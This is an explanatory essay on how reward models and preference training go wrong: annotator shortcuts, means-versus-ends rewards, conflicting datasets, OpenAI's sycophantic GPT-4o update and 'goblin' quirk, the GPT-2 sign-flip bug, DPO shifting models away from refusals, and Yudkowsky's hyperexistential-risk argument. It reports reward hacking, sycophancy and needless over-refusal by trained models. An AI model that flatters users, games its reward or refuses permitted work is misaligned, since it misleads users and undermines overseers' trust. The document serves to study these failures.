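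Suppose the model gives the wrong number "6" a probability of 50%, the right number "7" 40%, and various nonsense 10%. After it picks "6", the changes are −0.25 for "6", +0.20 for "7" and +0.05 for the nonsense. The update doesn't identify "7" as correct. "7" gains the most because it was already the most probable alternative.

The same rule can favour refusals. If the three responses to the bank-robbery request were single words, with probabilities of 50% for the harmful answer, 45% for a refusal and 5% for a substantive safe answer, penalising the harmful answer would change its logit by −0.25, the refusal's by +0.225 and the safe answer's by +0.025. With a step of exactly this size, the refusal would go from nine to eleven times as likely as the safe answer.

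Whether penalties lead to good answers therefore depends on the starting model. The untrained maths model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so when penalties made wrong solutions less likely, there were usually correct ones that could become more likely. Anthropic gives a chat model a similar advantage by first training it on revised answers.

The maths penalty also covers every bad response. If a model declines to solve a problem or writes nonsense, the program marks the answer wrong, so the model can avoid the penalty only by being correct. The program needed the right answers to do this, even though the model trained only on its failures. A chat model can avoid a penalty for harm by saying nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues note that their method stops changing the model on a problem once it no longer makes mistakes there. With a harm penalty, learning would likewise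 stop once the model refused every time, and it would never discover the better answer.

The sign of the reward is also clearer in maths, where a correct solution never scores below the average of its batch. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers who use a reward model often subtract the average score of a batch of responses, so a response counts as positive only if it beats that average. In the toy scoring rule, a refusal scores 0. Training reinforces it if the other three responses in the batch are robbery plans at −2, which make the average −1.5, and penalises it if they are safe answers at +2, which make the average +1.5. A policy that rarely writes a safe answer will therefore keep learning to refuse, even if the reward model gives every response the right sign.

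Even in maths, Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone. It didn't decline when they also rewarded correct solutions at a tenth of the strength, and this combined method matched the best single-attempt result of 76.6%. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, so a weaker starting model might gain less.

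The choice of negative examples also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible mistakes. For harm data, a near miss might be a good safe answer to the bank-robbery request with one dangerous detail added. If annotators compared it with the same answer without the detail, the two responses would be nearly identical, so the penalty would fall on the detail.

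## Specification errors when the direction is right

A reward model can score the better response higher in most comparisons and still put the wrong weight on one property of a response. This is a specification error, a difference between the objective the designers intended and the one their data, labels or code express. It can come from the instructions to annotators, the way they judge, the designers' assumptions about how they judge, or combining several sources of feedback.

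### Instructions and shortcuts

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 choices in which annotators picked the best of four summaries. OpenAI told the annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

OpenAI measured novelty (the percentage of summary sentences that don't appear in the source) and checked the accuracy of 30 summaries from each collection.

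| Summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.7% | 98.9% | not counted | not counted |
| GPT-2 before training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on annotators' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Trained by supervised learning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised learning, then annotators' choices | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

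The model copied the start of the text for 77.6% of news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with uninformative preamble. For Reddit posts, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2% when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay".

Copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copies were accurate, so a reward for accuracy reinforced copying. If nearly all the accurate summaries in the comparisons are copies, the labels can't separate a weight on accuracy from a weight on copying, just as they couldn't separate harm from substance in the constructed example.

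But OpenAI's comparisons also included human-written summaries, which almost never copy from the source and which the researchers found accurate. Annotators still strongly preferred the source's first three sentences, pasted in as a summary. The researchers disagreed because they thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. So annotators seem to have favored copying more than its accuracy justified, though they may have liked the pasted sentences for other reasons.

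OpenAI's explanation is that annotators want to work quickly, and "if the summary copies, then select it" is a very quick rule. The designers wanted the model to convey the main point accurately, but the annotators recorded which summary passed a fast check, and the model learned to pass that check. Some of these labels may be flipped, meaning that an annotator with more time would have chosen the other summary. Hiring more annotators wouldn't average out these errors, because the shortcut always favours copying.

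OpenAI suggests replacing overall comparisons with less ambiguous tasks, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or suggesting a correction. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both exist.

### Means taken for ends

Even careful annotators can prefer something only because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health.

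Rewarding the means a little might seem harmless, since it encourages the agent to work the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues built a world with three states to show that it can ruin the result:

- In the *common state* the agent earns 0 per step. It can try to leave, but each attempt has only a small chance of success.
- Leaving takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
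- Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, which pays a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average. A round trip then takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, or +5, instead of −1.

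| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making the round trip | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The learned reward is still far higher at the terminal goal than anywhere else, and its correlation with the true reward across the three states is 0.999. But an agent trained on it goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, because 5 points at every step add up to more than 100 points once in a hundred steps. The agent then gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world.

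Marklund and colleagues attribute the result to two properties of the environment. The agent can't return often to the high-reward state, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a step towards that reward.

Preference data can produce this error because people look ahead when they choose. The value of a state is the future reward that a good policy can expect from there, measured here relative to the policy's long-run average. Suppose annotators compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by the value of the state it leads to, but the training program treats their choices as based only on the reward within each step. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data linking all the states, the program then learns the states' values instead of their rewards.

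With the numbers above and the common state set to 0, the reward model would learn rewards of about 97 for the instrumental goal and 99 for the terminal goal. The two-point difference correctly predicts that 88% of annotators prefer moving on to staying. An agent trained on this reward stays anyway, because staying earns 97 at every step, while moving on earns 99 once and then nothing for about 98 steps. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of this kind would not reveal the problem.

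Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from therapy transcripts might credit each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the policy with the highest learned reward might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. A company would surely notice and correct this fault, but another instrumental goal could take its place.

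The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly. The ladder example is therefore better evidence than the therapist example that the problem occurs outside a proof, though it comes from a video game.

### A wrong model of the annotator

The three-state agent goes wrong because annotators don't judge by the standard the program assumes. Knox and colleagues argue that the usual method has the same fault, because it assumes that people judge clips by total reward, whereas they judge by regret.

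Knox and colleagues contrast total reward with regret using two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so its total reward is zero. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash but scrapes the wall and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second has the lower regret if scraping the wall was the best the driver could do. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second clip. The two standards can also give different results when luck is involved. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward even if it was a poor decision.

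What does a program learn if people choose by regret and the developer assumes total reward? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the highest it can expect if it first takes action a. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero for the best action and negative for all others. The advantages in a clip add up to minus its regret, which is why they explain the choices between clips.

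In the maze where each step has a reward of −0.1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −0.2 because the agent also has to walk back. If the developer uses these advantages as rewards, the highest possible total is zero, and an agent can get it only by taking a best action every time. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards always preserves the best policies. They suggest that this helps explain why the standard method works so well even though its assumption fits people poorly.

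In the three-state world, treating value as reward gave the worst possible result, whereas treating advantage as reward would be safe. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. The annotators choose the same way between those two steps in both cases, but the program assigns value to the state the agent reaches and advantage to the action it takes.

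Learned advantages are never exact. Adding the same constant to every step also doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't determine that constant. If every learned advantage in the maze is 0.15 too high, the agent again earns more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues find that the harm depends on such loops, and that errors can make an agent either avoid or seek the end of a task.

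One remedy is to subtract the best action's score from every action's score in each situation, so that the best action scores zero. Another is to skip the further training and take the action with the highest score. Knox and colleagues found no difference in performance between the two in 90 small simulated grid worlds. The simulated annotators chose by regret, so the results aren't evidence of how often people do.

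Interpreting the learned score as an advantage rather than a reward also makes better sense of how developers train chat models. An annotator who compares two replies in the middle of a conversation can consider where each would lead. Developers usually train the model to maximize the score of the current reply and ignore the scores of later turns. That choice would be arbitrary if the score were a reward, because later rewards should count too, but it is reasonable if the score is an advantage, which already includes the later consequences.

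### One feature with opposite signs

An objective can go wrong when a developer combines datasets, even if each one accurately records its annotators' wishes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. For each pair of responses, they converted both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small network to find 32 recurring differences in each dataset, and used a language model to describe each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

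Refusals had the largest effect in the data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's comparisons, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance by 14 points. The effects of jokes and informality also changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's data.

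Both results about refusals are understandable, because LMArena users had written the requests themselves and presumably wanted answers, while Anthropic had asked for judgements of harm. But developers commonly mix such datasets. If the two features were the same and their effects added up, it would take more than two of Anthropic's comparisons to offset one from LMArena, and an equal mixture would train the reward model to penalise refusals. A reward model also takes the request as input, so it might learn a different rule for each kind of request, but only if the kinds differ in some way it can detect.

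Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes alone and tested it on the safety questions of a standard benchmark. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on everything else did not change by more than the margin of error.

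Many users probably meant their votes, so these were not flipped labels in the usual sense. The researchers overruled the votes because they thought a model should refuse toxic requests, a judgment that came from outside the data.

A feature can also get the wrong sign because annotators saw it only where it didn't belong. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-wing. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to penalise the subject even when someone asks about it.

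### Auditing scores feature by feature

An audit can also start from the reward model's scores instead of the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, list the features that the designers wanted to reward and others that might have slipped in. A language model marks which features each response has, and the researchers then fit a regression:

score = constant for the request + sum of (weight × feature) + error

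Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's weight estimates how many points it adds when the other listed features stay the same. A weight with the wrong sign, or a large weight on something nobody meant to reward, suggests a specification error.

Revel and colleagues applied this to a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, before and after its training on Anthropic's comparisons. They used two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones. The weight on harmlessness went from −0.85 to +2.09, so training corrected its sign. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive. On these estimates, a plain harmless response scores above an eloquent harmful one, but eloquence may decide which of two harmless responses scores higher.

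The later version of the reward model agreed with the human label on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. The 26% it misranked included 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of the 26% may be mislabeled. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both misranked. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human labels are wrong.

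A regression can separate the effects of features only if they vary independently, so Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted too well. A regression also can't find features that nobody listed. Movva and colleagues' method is better at finding them, but the features it found recovered only about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The most direct way to test a feature's effect is to change that feature in a response and score the response again. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model disagreed with people more often.

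### User ratings as a proxy

Companies also train models on ratings from their users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI meant to reward answers that served people well, and a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong. But the ratings recorded whether people liked an answer, which can favour agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its earlier explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy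 in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Adding a useful signal to a reward can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 2. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.25 points (0.75 × −1 + 0.25 × 2). If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. Both signals may rank good answers above bad ones most of the time, so neither looks faulty on its own. OpenAI similarly reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually.

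OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but it judged the trial partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, which can't show where ratings and people's interests differ. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release.

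Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a more complicated pattern than people preferring flattery and human feedback therefore teaching it. They used a language model to judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

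| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified, because a model should agree with someone who is right. For invalid moral claims, the sign of the preference depends on the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may correctly reward agreement and still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. They recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims and rebalancing it before training.

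These datasets contain comparisons rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they don't show how strongly ChatGPT's ratings favoured agreement. But they make it doubtful that all human feedback has the same bias.

The same error can arise without any user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that well-meant rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not that most of them do.

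### The goblins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI traced an error in its models to the training of "Nerdy", an optional personality that changed ChatGPT's style. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The company had meant to reward good answers in that style, but Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned such creatures above otherwise similar answers that didn't. A feature audit needs this kind of comparison because it isolates a single feature. The reward could have scored most other qualities of an answer correctly and still given this one an unintended positive weight.

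The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making mentions about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. The habit also spread beyond the personality. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. Annotators might then compare two answers that both mention goblins, so choosing between them might not discourage the habit.

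OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool.

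## When the whole objective is reversed

A reward that favours goblins has one wrong weight. If the whole reward is accidentally given a minus sign, training optimises against the designers' goal as strongly as it would have optimised for it, as happened at OpenAI in 2019.

### The GPT-2 sign bug

OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way when a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

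"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This explanation is puzzling at first, because the penalty keeps the text coherent, and flipping it too seems like it should have made the text less coherent.

The two sign flips described in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" make sense if "reward" means the whole training objective, r − β·KL. The paper uses the word for both this expression and the score r. Negating the whole expression gives −r + β·KL, which turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the original model. Flipping the sign of the KL term again restores the penalty and gives −r − β·KL. The paper's description of a model that pursued negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language" supports this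 reading.

| What training maximises | Text it favours |
|---|---|
| r − β·KL (intended) | Fluent and happy |
| −r + β·KL (everything negated) | Gibberish |
| r + β·KL (only the penalty negated) | Gibberish |
| −r − β·KL (only the score negated) | Fluent, of the lowest-scoring kind |

A KL bonus produces gibberish because it favors text that the original model was unlikely to write. If a policy always writes the same continuation, its KL is log(1/ρ), where ρ is the probability that the original model gave to that continuation. GPT-2 chose each continuation's 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so at least one possible continuation has a probability no higher than 1/50,257^24, which makes its KL at least 260. With β = 0.1, the value OpenAI used for news summaries, the bonus is at least 26 points. The scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so the bonus would far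 outweigh them.

Leaving out the penalty is enough to ruin the text. In a test with an automatic sentiment score, a model trained without the penalty wrote strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

With the KL penalty, the reversed model stays fluent but can still change a great deal. In its sentiment runs, OpenAI adjusted β automatically to hold the KL at about 10. If a model writes only one kind of text but keeps the relative probabilities of those texts unchanged, its KL from the original model is log(1/f), where f is that kind's share of the original model's output. A KL of 10 corresponds to a share of about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run had the same target, its model could write only explicit text without exceeding it, as long as at least that share of the original model's output was explicit.

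The automatic adjustment would also have made a reversed penalty much worse. It raised β by up to 2% at a time whenever the KL was too high. With the penalty reversed, β multiplies a bonus, so raising it increases the KL further, which makes the program raise β again.

A single mistake can have the same result as OpenAI's bug, which needed two flips because it negated the whole expression. If a developer trains the reward model on harm labels without inverting them, the learned score is −r. The program computes the KL penalty separately, so the penalty keeps its sign, and the policy maximises −r − β·KL.

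### What the instructions put at the bottom of the scale

The reversed objective favored negative sentiment. The model wrote explicit text because the workers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive.

OpenAI says it told people to give explicit text very low ratings, but the workers only picked the best of four continuations. Under the instructions, explicit text should always lose. Suppose that a gloomy continuation wins 10% of the time against three ordinary ones, and an explicit continuation wins 1% of the time through carelessness. A reward model fitted to these choices scores gloomy text 1.1 points below ordinary text and explicit text 3.5 points below it. The reversed objective then scores explicit text 2.4 points above gloomy text.

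The same bug would have done less damage in OpenAI's other style task, where workers picked the most vividly descriptive continuation and counted only physical details. Reversing that objective would reward text with no physical detail, which is dull but harmless. How bad a reversed model's output is therefore depends on what the annotators were told to avoid.

OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output", which is true only on the reward model's learned scale. The workers had picked the best continuations, and nobody had asked them to find the worst text they could imagine. Their picks give little information about how bad the other continuations are.

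Testing the reward model on trusted pairs would probably not have caught the bug. The KL penalty isn't part of the reward model, so an error that affected both signs was probably in the code that trained the policy. The reward model could have ranked every pair correctly while the policy was trained toward the opposite ranking. Someone has to read the policy's outputs to catch such an error.

### Correct labels, opposite behaviour

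A model can also end up doing the opposite of what its labels ask without a sign error anywhere. This has happened with DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs. Let u be the logarithm of π/ρ for a response, so that u is positive if training has made the response more likely. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β(u(chosen) − u(rejected)))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose the policy starts with a 40% chance of writing each response and a 20% chance of writing something else.

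| | Chosen | Rejected | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After training, as intended | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% |
| After training, displaced | 4% | 0.4% | 95.6% |

In both of the last two rows, the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58. The losses are equal because of the missing zero point: adding the same constant to both values of u leaves the loss unchanged. But probabilities must add up to 100%, so any probability the two responses lose goes to responses that no annotator compared.

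Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that the probability can shift to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, a model responded to a statement with one word of agreement or disagreement. They used DPO to train it on a single statement, with one word marked as preferred to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

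| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Mainly variants of "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "Yes" |

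The drop in the last row is the largest but is harmless, because the model switched from "Yes" to other ways of writing "yes". The serious reversals happened when the two words in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

A simplified calculation shows how training a language model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it answer "Yes". Each word's logit depends on how well a list of numbers for that word matches the model's internal state. Suppose each list has only one number, which measures how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes". Each unit of movement adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". If the probabilities start at 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never", two units of movement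 change them to 76%, 24% and 0.4%. As intended, "No" has gained on "Never", going from 8.5 times as likely to about 63 times as likely, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

Real models use a list of thousands of numbers for each word, and training changes these lists as well as the state. Razin and colleagues prove that the same two things still matter: how similar the two words' lists are, and which other words lie in the direction of their difference.

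For longer responses, they derived a score for how similar the model's internal states are while it processes the two responses. On two public preference datasets, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the two responses in each pair were by this score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. With the least similar pairs, the preferred responses became more likely, as intended. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

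### Training a model to refuse

The researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a separate reward model picked the winner.

Training meant to make the models refuse made them refuse less often. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on new requests. The training had no other goal that could have competed with refusing.

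In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, like the pair "No" and "Never". Training on these pairs moved probability from refusals to compliance. Picking their winners at random gave similar results, so poor tie-breaking can't explain the drop in refusals.

A test on trusted pairs could miss this failure too. The policy may still rank the preferred refusal above the rejected one in every pair, and the test doesn't measure how likely the policy is to write either.

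The drop disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has worked well for general training, where displacement may often be harmless. Their two chat models were small and initially refused most of the requests, which is why many pairs contained two refusals. A developer who gives an already cautious model more safety training could face the same situation.

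Displaced probability doesn't always go to harmful answers. *Suan* (2026), which proposes another safety-training method, reports a comparison in which DPO achieved some of the best harmlessness scores but also produced more needless refusals and poorer answers. The labels alone are not enough to predict whether a model will shift toward harmful answers or toward refusals.

Later methods try to keep the preferred response from losing probability. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty. If t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the response contributes t·log t to the penalty, weighted by its old probability. This contribution is zero at t = 1 but negative at t = 0.37, so a response that loses about two-thirds of its probability slightly lowers the penalty. Over all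 possible responses, the probability gained by other responses raises the penalty at least as much as these negative contributions lower it. But DPO's loss is the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the data, and then probability gained by responses outside the data adds nothing to the penalty.

Pipano and colleagues prove that, with the penalty restricted in this way, the best policy gives each response in the data at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the data scores at least as well. They replace t·log t with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. The resulting loss applies ten times the usual β to a preferred response that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, which counteracts the fall. In their experiments, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard tests.

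*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a term designed to conserve the combined probability of the two responses. In the 40/40/20 example, this term would keep their total near 80%, which would rule out the displaced outcome. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected response once that response is already very unlikely. Researchers have not settled on one remedy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

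### Keeping a system far from the opposite of its values

GPT-2's explicit stories harmed nobody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks of advanced AI, considers what the same kind of error could do in a system powerful enough to reshape the world. His argument appears in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly, such as endless torture.

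The argument begins with a system that contains a function V, which exactly describes everything people value by giving every outcome its correct score. Because V scores every outcome, it must also identify the outcomes with the lowest scores.

Yudkowsky then supposes that the designers aren't certain the system will pursue V correctly. One error could make it pursue −V. V and −V are as far apart as two rewards can be by the EPIC measure, but they may differ by one character in the system's design. Extortion could also lead to the minimum of V. Threatening that outcome is the most effective way to force the system to do something, so a system that gives in to threats gives others a reason to prepare to cause it.

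He also argues that few goals would lead to fates worse than death. Most simple goals, pursued by a very powerful system, would kill us because the system would use the world's matter for something else. To make people suffer indefinitely, a system would need a goal that singles out such outcomes. Designers can keep a powerful system far from such goals, but not far from the risk of extinction, since any system able to save the world could also destroy it after a small change. They can only try to prevent the errors that would lead to extinction, just as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34.

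Because these outcomes are so bad, he thinks even a tiny reduction in their probability is worth having. He therefore advises that early systems should not represent all of V, especially the parts that distinguish between fates worse than death. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. Reversing its objective might still be fatal, but wouldn't direct it towards anything worse than death. The advice also rules out telling an early system to "learn all human values", because any information that determines V also determines its minimum.

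The argument depends on the target being small, which Yudkowsky admits is partly a hope. The GPT-2 case supports his claim that a system that can identify what to avoid can easily be turned towards it. It is weaker evidence about fates worse than death, which weren't in OpenAI's instructions.

### Decoys and double-ended objectives

An apparently easy fix is to make the objective rank some harmless event below even the worst outcome for people. Yudkowsky considers the objective U = V + W, where W makes one absurd event the worst possible outcome: a piece of paper has a particular long number written on it, derived from the word "Nopenopenope". Suppose V ranges from −100 to +100 and W subtracts 1,000 if such a paper exists. Under −U, the worst outcome for people scores +100, while producing the paper adds 1,000. A system maximizing −U would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and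 an extortionist would threaten to do the same.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would undo this protection. It could work out that nobody would write that number on paper if W didn't exist. Since its objective favors preventing those papers, it would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it builds.

He suggests a possible repair: choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Removing W would then no longer prevent the event. The designers would have to weight W heavily enough for the system to make a small effort to avoid the event, but not so heavily that it neglected V.

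A decoy also fails if the error reverses only part of the objective. If the objective becomes −V + W, for example, the system pursues the opposite of human values and still avoids the papers. OpenAI's bug shows that one change to the code can affect the signs of two terms separately.

The worry about self-modification hardly applies to training today's models, because a language model doesn't edit the reward function that trains it. OpenAI could have told its workers to rank any continuation containing a certain nonsense word below all others, and added enough examples for the reward model to learn the rule. The reversed model might then have repeated the nonsense word instead of writing explicit text.

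Participants in online debates about such errors credit Stuart Armstrong with another idea, which is to give one excellent outcome a score of +1, a second excellent outcome −1, and everything else 0. The system then reaches an excellent outcome whether it maximises or minimises this function. A more practical version multiplies an ordinary objective U, with values from 0 to 1, by a trivial feature X that the system can easily set to +1 or −1.

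For a chat model, X could be +1 if the response ends with a full stop and −1 if it doesn't. Rescaling the intended scores for the bank-robbery request to run from 0 to 1 gives:

| Response | U | X·U with a full stop | X·U without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substantive safe answer | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The safe answer has both the highest and lowest values, and the harmful answer falls between them. Neither maximising nor minimising therefore selects the harmful answer, and a sign error removes only a full stop.

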